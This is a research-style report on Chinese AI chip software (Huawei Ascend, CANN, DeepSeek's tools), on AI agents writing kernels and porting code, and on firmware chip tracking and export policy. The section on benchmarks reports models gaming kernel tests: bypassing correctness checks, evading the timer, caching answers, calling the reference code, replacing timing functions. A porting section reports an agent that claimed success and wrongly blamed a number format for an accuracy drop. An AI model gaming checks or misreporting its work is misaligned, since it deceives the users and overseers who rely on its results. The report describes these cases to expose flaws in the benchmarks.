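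China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in November 2026, comes closest to replacing the whole American stack. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes training on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, and 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the company used MindSpore throughout. The model came third for coding on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, ten points ahead of a July version of V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model. That result does not put Xing4.1 level with the best Chinese systems, but the model is clearly more than a demonstration. China Telecom also published the weights and a 32-page account of its methods, which should save other developers some of the work.

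Smaller teams can use Ascend too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small language model on 2.8 trillion tokens in about 28 days with only 128 Ascend chips.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Chinese chips used | Work done on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Full training |
| TeleChat3-MoE (2025) | China Telecom and Huawei | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | Thousands of Ascend | Full training |
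| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | Chinese chips | Training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek; retrained by a Shenzhen team | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Further training of the finished model |
| Xing4.1-Preview (2026) | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Full training |

The Shenzhen project in the table shows why the kind of training matters. The team further trained all the parameters of DeepSeek's finished model to make it better at turning business problems into mathematics. The training reached 34.9% utilisation, according to 凤凰网科技, as good as DeepSeek's own figure for V3. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes two sets of training software for the project, one of them an Ascend version of TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for large training runs.

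But the run lasted only about 11 hours (a little over 1,500 steps at 27 seconds each), whereas training such a model from scratch takes weeks or months. The result shows that Huawei's software can handle a complicated new model, but not that it can do so reliably for months. The team also had expert help, because Huawei's technical services division took part. 凤凰网科技 calls this the first such project by a third party, but James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes the team as led by Huawei.

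The main evidence against using Ascend for training comes from DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend to run models. Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend by then, but it had chosen the model's design to suit the chip, and its team could get help from CANN's developers. DeepSeek was probably trying to make Huawei's software work with its own design.

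Training on Chinese chips was still unusual in mid-2026. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training. Two weeks later, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that more laboratories were experimenting with moving earlier stages of training to domestic chips.

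### Running finished models on Ascend

A company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and run it on Huawei's. DeepSeek began to make this easier in September 2025, when it released an experimental model that worked with Huawei's CANN software at release. In April 2026, it released its V4 models with versions for both Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's chips.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released six software tools for Ascend, each matching one it had already published for Nvidia's chips. The most important is a version of the kernel language TileLang. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) lists the other five as DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for sending data between chips, FlashMLA for attention, TileKernels for simpler operations and DeepSelect for picking out data. DeepSeek says the tools come close to the hardware's maximum speed in several important tests.

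These tools may also help with training. According to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026), DeepSeek wrote most of its V4 training kernels in TileLang and says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This removes one obstacle to another attempt at training on Ascend, though a long run on thousands of chips also needs reliable hardware and communication between chips.

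Shan and Patel (2026) explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek wanted this partnership because it cannot buy as much computing power as it needs, and Huawei wanted it because it has no leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. They also consider the stack already mature, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience three months earlier, unless it is mature only for users like DeepSeek, whose engineers can write their own kernels and get direct help from Huawei.

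On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek said the chips were already handling a large volume of real requests, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the answer to begin, then received about 138 tokens a second.

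Those response times depend heavily on caching. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input tokens, for example from earlier in a long conversation. The chips therefore processed only about 2,800 new tokens for an average request. At full load, each chip handled 930,000 input tokens a second including the stored tokens, or 26,000 excluding them.

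Caching is normal in a commercial service, so it does not invalidate the result. DeepSeek estimated that each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17) an hour at off-peak prices. The figures do not show how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend, or whether Nvidia's chips would do the same work more cheaply. But the result is the best evidence so far that Huawei's stack can support a major AI service.

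DeepInfer's licence lets other companies use and change the program freely, so they can start from code that works under heavy traffic instead of repeating repairs like Yu's. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed itself to one supplier.

### A dozen incompatible stacks

The House Select Committee on the CCP took a much less favourable view in April 2026. It found that most Chinese companies still relied on CUDA, while about a dozen Chinese chipmakers offered mutually incompatible software stacks. Its sources for this finding date from 2024 and 2025, before most of DeepSeek's work with Huawei, so they may understate how usable Ascend has become. However, other companies' chips have not all improved alongside Ascend.

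Incompatible stacks multiply the work of moving software between chips. If ten popular models must each be adapted separately to twelve kinds of chip, engineers have to make 120 versions. If all the models used one language and every chipmaker supported it, ten models and twelve compilers would be enough in principle, apart from the tuning for each chip. DeepSeek hopes that other chipmakers will follow the example of its Ascend version of TileLang. But Huawei has no obvious reason to help its competitors, and each chipmaker gains if developers learn its own tools.

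The committee also found that the largest Chinese companies trained their most advanced models abroad on American chips and used domestic chips mostly for less demanding work. Alibaba, for instance, reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia. The committee also cites a February 2026 report in which an American official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the export ban.

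Meituan and China Telecom have since shown that models can be trained on Chinese chips, but companies with access to Nvidia's chips have mostly kept using Nvidia. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres may force some of these companies to try training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Software or chips?

The best users of Huawei's Ascend chips no longer lose very much to poor software, and the shortage of good chips limits them far more. They reach 30% to 35% utilisation, compared with perhaps 40% on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. At 30% utilisation for Huawei and 40% for Nvidia, Nvidia's chips would do about 35 times as much useful work. Software as good as Nvidia's would only reduce that to 26 times.

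Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint, according to Senate testimony by Feith (2026). In December 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 marks out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). Yan has a reason to blame the chips rather than the company's own work, but rising prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei and Cambricon raised the prices of some AI chips by 20% to 50% within two months, according to a September headline that appears beneath 龙's article, *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. If bad software were putting off most customers, Huawei would have unsold chips and little reason to raise prices.

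Software is a bigger problem for developers without expert teams. Expert teams reached the utilisation figures after months of tuning, and the figures do not include that time. A university group or small company may never reach the same utilisation.

Manufacturing problems also make the software harder to write. Shan and Patel explain that many of Huawei's processors and memory stacks fall short of specification. Huawei sells them anyway, in several versions with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. A kernel tuned for one version of the Ascend 950 may therefore run worse on another.

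### Did export controls cause the replacement effort?

The dates show that Chinese companies began to replace American AI software before the US restricted AI chips in 2022:

| Date | Chinese software and policy | American restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Made in China 2025" sets a goal of technological self-reliance | Refusal of Intel processors for Tianhe-2 |
| 2016 | Baidu releases PaddlePaddle | |
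| October 2018 | Huawei announces Ascend, CANN and MindSpore | |
| May 2019 | | Huawei added to the Entity List |
| March 2020 | Huawei makes MindSpore open source | |
| October 2022 | | First broad controls on AI chips |
| April 2025 | | Licences required for Nvidia's H20 |
| August 2025 | Huawei begins to open CANN | |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek releases a model with CANN support | |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its Ascend tools | |

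Huawei would very probably have developed CANN even without US restrictions. It announced its full AI stack seven months before it was put on the Entity List. It also had a commercial motive, as Google and AMD did when they wrote alternatives to CUDA even though no government was stopping them from buying Nvidia's chips.

It is less clear that China would have sought independence without any American pressure. The US refused to supply processors for the Tianhe-2 supercomputer shortly before China published its 2015 plan, though the government must have started drafting the plan earlier.

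The chip controls had more effect on other Chinese AI companies, most of which had used Nvidia while they could. Fixing Ascend's problems became worth their engineers' time only once they could not get enough Nvidia chips. The controls were not the only cause, because demand for AI also grew hugely in the same years and the Chinese government pressed companies to buy domestic products. But DeepSeek had little reason to write Ascend versions of tools that already worked on Nvidia's chips, except that it could not buy enough of them.

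## Does AI that writes code make software easier to replace?

Software is hard to replace largely because rewriting it takes so much labour. Meta needed a large team to make its models run fast on AMD's chips, and expert users of Huawei's Ascend chips spent months on tuning. AI can now do part of this work. It writes individual kernels fairly well and can move small projects to another kind of chip within hours. There is much less evidence that it can build the software for training on thousands of chips.

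### Testing whether a model can write a fast kernel

A kernel has to be correct and fast. Speed is usually harder to achieve, because two kernels can do the same arithmetic and take very different times. A matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so a good kernel copies small blocks of the matrices into the chip's fastest memory and loads the next blocks while it works on those. The best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Engineers find it by repeatedly changing the kernel and timing it, and an AI agent can do the same.

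*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test of 250 tasks. Each task is a piece of PyTorch code, and the model must write a faster replacement. A hundred tasks are single operations, a hundred combine several operations, and fifty are whole neural networks. The test compares the outputs of the two versions on five random inputs and times both versions. The main score, fast₁, is the share of tasks on which the new code is both correct and faster than PyTorch.

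In February 2025 the best models managed this on fewer than 20% of tasks. OpenAI's o1 scored 10% on single operations, 24% on combinations and 12% on whole networks. Letting models see error messages and timings before trying again raised the best score on combinations from 36% to 72%.

### How models gamed the tests

Some early claims of huge speed-ups were wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that made kernels 10 to 100 times faster, then admitted within days that the system had bypassed the correctness check. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that moved its work to a separate queue on the chip, which the timer did not cover. The model also stored answers and reused them when the same inputs came up again. In *Kevin* (2025), a small model called the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace.

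Better models still cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other agents replaced the timing function.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repairs flaws in the original test. One flaw let GPT-5.5 cheat on ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5's program scored a 374-fold speed-up by returning them unchanged. The repaired test adds negative, larger and smaller numbers. It also turns on a fast mode for matrix arithmetic, which the original comparison left off even though PyTorch users can enable it with one line.

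With these changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Using a fairer baseline lowered the average more than excluding the cheating did. GPT-5.5 still wrote correct kernels for at least 96% of the tasks at each level, and beat PyTorch on about half of them. AI could do more by late 2026 than these scores suggest, because the models dated from May or earlier and could not revise their kernels after seeing the results.

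Agents that can revise their code do better, but how much better depends on the code they start from. *KernelShift* (2026) compared agents with human experts on Arm processors. Claude Opus 4.8's kernels averaged 2.6 times the speed of the experts' kernels in ncnn, an open-source library, but only 0.7 times the speed of those in KleidiAI, Arm's own library. The ncnn kernels had a lot of room for improvement because they reached less than a tenth of the hardware's limit, compared with 43% for KleidiAI. Nvidia's cuBLAS is probably more like KleidiAI, so its most heavily used kernels will be the hardest for AI to match.

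### Chips with little public code

Models learn to program largely from public code, and little of it is for AI chips. Even CUDA made up only 0.073% of one large public collection, according to Ouyang and colleagues. There is far less for Ascend. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiKernelBench*, measured the effect by giving seven models the same 285 tasks on three kinds of chip. These are the best results from a single attempt:

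| Chip | Best model | Code compiled | Correct | Correct and at least as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4% | 52.6% | 26.0% |
| Google TPU | Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Huawei Ascend | DeepSeek-V3 | 10.2% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Ascend code is also unusually demanding, because the programmer must explicitly move data between the chip's memories and write a second program that decides how to divide the data. The models often called functions that did not exist. But when Wen and colleagues showed three of them a similar kernel, their success rate on matrix multiplication rose from zero to between 24% and 35%. Much of the problem was therefore missing information, which Huawei can supply.

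Researchers have since found several ways to supply it. In *AscendCraft*, Wen, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a model write each kernel in a simpler language and then translate it into Ascend code in stages. Of the kernels, 46.2% matched or beat PyTorch's standard speed. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes training a model to write kernels for Moore Threads, another Chinese chipmaker. If this works for many chips, having a dozen incompatible Chinese software stacks would be less of a drawback.

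Huawei reports the best results so far. In *CANNBot-CAKE*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes a kernel, runs it on the chip, repairs it and records what it learned in a shared reference for later runs. They tested it on the 53 operations in Huawei's own benchmark, *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to resist cheating. Each operation has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. The system passed every public case and 98.3% of the hidden ones, and its kernels averaged 1.33 times the baseline speed.

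That is far from 2.5%, although the tests differ and Huawei's system had many attempts. Huawei also wrote both the system and the test, and counted the best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark. On the hardest operations, the kernels were probably often slower than the baseline. Huawei's system averaged 63 out of 100 on the hidden cases for those operations, while a correct kernel that only matches the baseline scores 75 under Gao and colleagues' formula.

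In one example, Huawei's system used 20 rounds and 1,037 language-model calls to write a kernel for a new operation that had no official optimised one, and cut the running time of its first working version by 47%. The kernel then failed 12 of its 20 official test cases because its two parts used different memory layouts on the grading chip, a different version of the Ascend 910. The system fixed the fault in the last round. Such faults could well recur, since Huawei also sells its newer chips in several versions.

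Improving kernels that experts have already written is harder. *AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen institute behind *SLAI T-Rex*, tested whether agents could speed up 17 existing Ascend kernels. About 70% of the combinations of model and agent software achieved an average speed-up of less than 1.2 times.

A faster kernel also saves time only on the part of a model's computation that it performs. One kernel in *AscendGYM* takes 8.8% of the computing time in a small Qwen model, so doubling its speed would cut the total by 4.4%.

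### Moving whole projects to another chip

Moving a large scientific program off CUDA by hand can take months, according to *Kaizen* (2026). AI agents can move small ones much faster. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on moving ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia chip to Google's TPUs. After the move, eight projects either still supported the original paper's main claim or matched the original code's results on the Nvidia chip. One ran but gave worse results, and one never worked.

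The median project took the agent 1.9 hours and cost $9.74 in model use, though people had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, and about half of the failures produced no error message.

After the move, training took between a third of the original time and 2.6 times as long, and five of the nine working projects were cheaper to run on the TPU. In a separate test with the TorchTPU backend, one project trained 1.86 times faster than on the Nvidia chip and cost 25% less. The Nvidia chip was an L4, a modest model, so these figures do not show that TPUs beat Nvidia's best chips.

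The projects were also small enough to run on one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, and they stayed in PyTorch, so the agent did not have to replace the framework. There is some evidence from larger jobs at Google and Anthropic, though both companies were describing their own tools. Sun and colleagues note that Google used AI agents to move production models from TensorFlow to JAX 6.4 to 8 times faster than engineers could by hand. Anthropic reported preparing a task for an AMD chip in three days instead of up to a year.

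### Rebuilding closed programs

AI also makes it easier to copy software whose source code is secret. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to recover source code from finished commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years for a single game. People had also used AI to make largely working imitations of Adobe's programs and Microsoft Office.

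A program is easiest to rebuild when someone can check the copy against the original. A hobbyist can compile the new code for a game and compare it with the version on sale, so an agent can find out immediately whether each change was right and keep trying without human help. Kernel tests work the same way, comparing a new kernel's output with that of PyTorch, which every developer already has.

The same method could work on Nvidia's closed libraries. Anyone with an Nvidia chip and a copy of cuBLAS can run the library on test matrices, record the results and running times, and use them to test a replacement. Matching the results would be much easier than matching the speed on a different chip.

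Chip-design software is harder to copy in this way. A rebuilt tool also needs confidential data from the factory, and its users may not discover a mistake until the finished chip fails. Customers of a cloud service don't receive a program they could take apart. AI therefore most weakens the protection of closed software that people already run on their own computers, such as CUDA.

### What tests on one chip miss

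*AscendGYM* and *KernelBench* test kernels on a single chip, but a large training run also depends on how thousands of chips work together. Sun and colleagues found a serious error in an agent's version of a training program that used only four chips. Training software often caps the size of each update so that one unusual batch of data cannot change the model too much. The original program capped the combined update from 32 examples once. The agent's version capped each chip's update from its eight examples, then averaged the results.

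Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.9%, probably for this reason, which put it below the older method the project was meant to beat. The program finished without errors, and the agent reported success. When the researchers asked about the drop, the agent attributed it to the TPU's number format, although a one-chip run with the same format had matched the Nvidia result.

An agent can test 80 versions of a kernel on one chip. Testing 80 versions of a communication library for ten minutes each on 8,000 chips would take about 107,000 chip-hours, nearly 4% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Simulations and smaller clusters could replace some of these tests, but some faults appear only at full scale. This kind of trial and error would be especially hard for a developer short of chips.

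Rare numerical errors are also hard to catch. If a kernel gives a wrong answer on one input in a thousand, five random tests will miss the fault 99.5% of the time, yet a long training run may call the kernel millions of times. Kernels that compile but give wrong numbers are common enough on Ascend that *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) presents an agent just for repairing them. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) uses a stricter check, running each new kernel inside a complete AI framework and measuring whether the model's answers get worse.

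Hardware faults make diagnosis harder still, because correct code can give a wrong answer on a failing chip. An agent that gets a wrong result has to work out whether the cause is its own kernel, another layer of software or the hardware. Checking results against known correct answers helps little if the fault appears once a week on one chip among thousands.

### Could access to coding models become the scarcer input?

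If developers rely more on AI to replace software, access to the best coding models may matter more than access to the software itself. In *AscendGYM*, Claude Opus 5 sped up all 17 kernels, seven of them more than twofold. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, produced correct kernels for only 10 of the 17 and submitted nothing for five.

Some of that gap may come from the agent software around the model. GLM-5.3 got this result in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which may not suit it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra averaged a speed-up of 1.69 times in Codex but only 1.05 times in Claude Code.

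The owner of a hosted model can cut users off immediately, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But the Shenzhen institute tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though neither company officially offers its models in mainland China.

Chinese developers also have alternatives. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) describes agents that write Ascend kernels using only open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, which also run on Ascend chips. Notes from earlier work can help too. In *AscendGYM*, an agent that started with five lessons from previous runs did better at every budget than the same agent without them.

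Withholding a coding model would also not affect the kernels it had already written. A kernel is a small file that anyone can copy, so one team with a few weeks' access to a leading model could supply every other user of the same chip.

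## Can software on the chip enforce limits on hardware?

Software may be more useful as a way to enforce limits on chips than as something to withhold. An Nvidia chip cannot run without Nvidia's firmware, and its owner cannot replace that firmware with another company's. The firmware could help confirm where the chip is, or prevent it from running without a valid licence. Nvidia has begun to track the location of some of its chips, but licences that can switch off an AI chip exist only as research designs.

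### How a chip could enforce a licence

The chipmaker digitally signs each version of the firmware with a secret key. It also builds into the chip a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. When the chip starts, permanent code in the silicon checks the firmware's signature. If anyone has changed the firmware, the check fails and the chip does not load it. Nvidia's H100 already works this way, which protects its owner from hackers planting their own code.

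Each H100 also has its own secret key, which Nvidia installs at the factory and the owner cannot read. The chip signs messages with this key, so a remote computer can confirm which chip sent them.

In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed using security features like these for "offline licensing", in which an AI chip works only while it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

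1. The owner asks the regulator for a licence for a particular chip.
2. The regulator signs a short file that contains the chip's serial number and a limit, such as an amount of computation.
3. The owner copies the file to the machine, which does not need an internet connection.
4. The firmware checks the signature and serial number, then subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new file.

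The firmware must record which licences it has used, or the owner could reuse one. It must also reject older versions of itself, or the owner could install one without the licence check. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 appears to have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia could add licensing through a firmware update. Someone with expensive equipment could still attack the chip physically, but might struggle to do so reliably on thousands of chips.

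Researchers at RAND have proposed a different limit that would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. The buyer could run trained models but could not easily combine the chips into a large training cluster.

Nvidia has restricted the use of its chips through software before. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. Nvidia released the RTX 3060, whose driver detected the calculations for mining Ethereum and cut their speed by about half. The driver, firmware and chip checked one another to stop owners from simply removing the limit, but the restriction did not last.

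Mining was also easier to recognise than AI training would be, because Ethereum miners all used the same algorithm. Training a model and running one both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so firmware would struggle to allow one and block the other. A limit on total computation or on the number of connected chips avoids this problem because it applies whatever the chip is calculating, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

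### How a signal's delay reveals a chip's location

A location check needs a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

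maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,000 km

If a server in Singapore receives the reply in under 20 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, the large Chinese island to its south. Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least that long. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip cannot appear closer than it is. The random number stops the smuggler from preparing an answer in advance.

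A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because cables rarely follow a straight line and busy network equipment adds delay. A chip in Malaysia might seem to be far outside the country, so the servers need to be fairly close to the data centres they check. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring buildings it is in.

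GPS is much more precise than delay-based checks but easier to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The think tank judged that chipmakers could soon add delay-based checks fairly cheaply, using only software. But a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shanghai, so the checks still depend on how well the hardware protects the key.

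CSET has since made a more detailed and cautious assessment. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise describes how CSET's researchers compared in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and three electronic ways of locating chips. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls ping-based, met all four criteria.

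The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Even so, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to significant shortcomings in location checks. It recommends using pings to generate leads and inspections to follow them up.

In a scheme like this, a chip that fails the check keeps working, and the regulator has to find out why it responded incorrectly or not at all. Smuggling becomes riskier and more expensive, but a smuggler who has already got the chips to China can still use them.

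A chip's correct location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, which depends on who the customer is.

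### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

A security mechanism does not have to involve software. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular audits at the customer's site, or a certificate from an American company that all its chips were accounted for and under its secure control. It would also have accepted pings to a trusted server. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version that gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

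Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March text for requiring "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The objection is a good one, though Rehman has no legal training. Pings avoid the problem because a server can send them at any time.

The proposal is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. The House could vote on it within days.

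The chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) gives it some support, noting that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

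In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes reports that the tool estimates location from data about the server and from communication delays.

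On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Their customers might include Chinese developers, and chips could plausibly go missing from their data centres. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year.

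| Measure | What it does | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Stops a chip from loading altered firmware | In use on Nvidia's data-centre chips |
| Fleet Intelligence | Reports a chip's identity and location | In use on over 100,000 GPUs; compulsory for some cloud companies from an unannounced date |
| Pings from independent servers | Show that a chip is within a certain distance | Demonstrated on H100s |
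| Offline licence | Slows or stops a chip without a valid licence | Research design |
| Limit on connected chips | Makes a large training cluster impractical | Research design |

### The dispute over built-in controls

Nvidia mainly objects that criminals or hostile states could also exploit a control built for the US government. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, and that adding them would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that let the US government decode messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

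This objection is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a location check. Anyone who stole the key to an off switch could shut down thousands of data-centre chips at once. An offline licence needs no remote command, but a bug or a regulator's delay in issuing new licences could stop honest customers' work. A reply to a ping reveals only a rough location, though the code that handles the ping might still have a security flaw. CSET suggests that a certified third party should run the servers, which would avoid giving that job to a chipmaker with an interest in the results.

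The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that pings protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It also argues that they could increase exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it could check that the chips stayed where they should. The export argument is plausible for Malaysia or Singapore, where the US worries mainly about chips being sent on to China, but it would not persuade a buyer who distrusted the US government.

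The Chinese government has expressed this distrust publicly. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any backdoor, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. The Chinese government also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation may have been partly a pretext, but the American proposals made the accusation easier to believe. In July 2026 China denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

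If foreign buyers lost trust in Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would lose few sales in the short term, because Huawei has no chips to spare for them. Nvidia could lose more if Huawei's output grows, because Huawei could then advertise chips without American controls. Buyers of Huawei's chips would still have to trust the Chinese government not to demand controls of its own.

### Why the check has to be in the firmware

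A licence check in an Nvidia chip's firmware would be harder to remove than one in public code, because the chip rejects any firmware that Nvidia has not signed. A check in PyTorch or in the public part of Nvidia's Linux driver would be useless, because anyone could delete those few lines.

The firmware's source code would not have to be secret, as long as only Nvidia could sign a working version. Publishing it might reassure customers, who could check it for a hidden off switch, but it would also help attackers find mistakes. Nvidia currently keeps its firmware closed.

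Even a perfect check works only on chips whose makers include it. The US can compel Nvidia and AMD to include one, but Huawei and Cambricon have no reason to enforce American limits. Built-in controls would therefore restrict a smaller share of China's computing power as Chinese chipmakers produced more chips.

Firmware limits are also hard to impose on chips already in China. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024 and 2025. Their owners can keep the old firmware and have no reason to install a version that reports the chips' location or requires a licence. Nvidia could require the new firmware for future versions of CUDA, but an owner who refused would lose only the updates.
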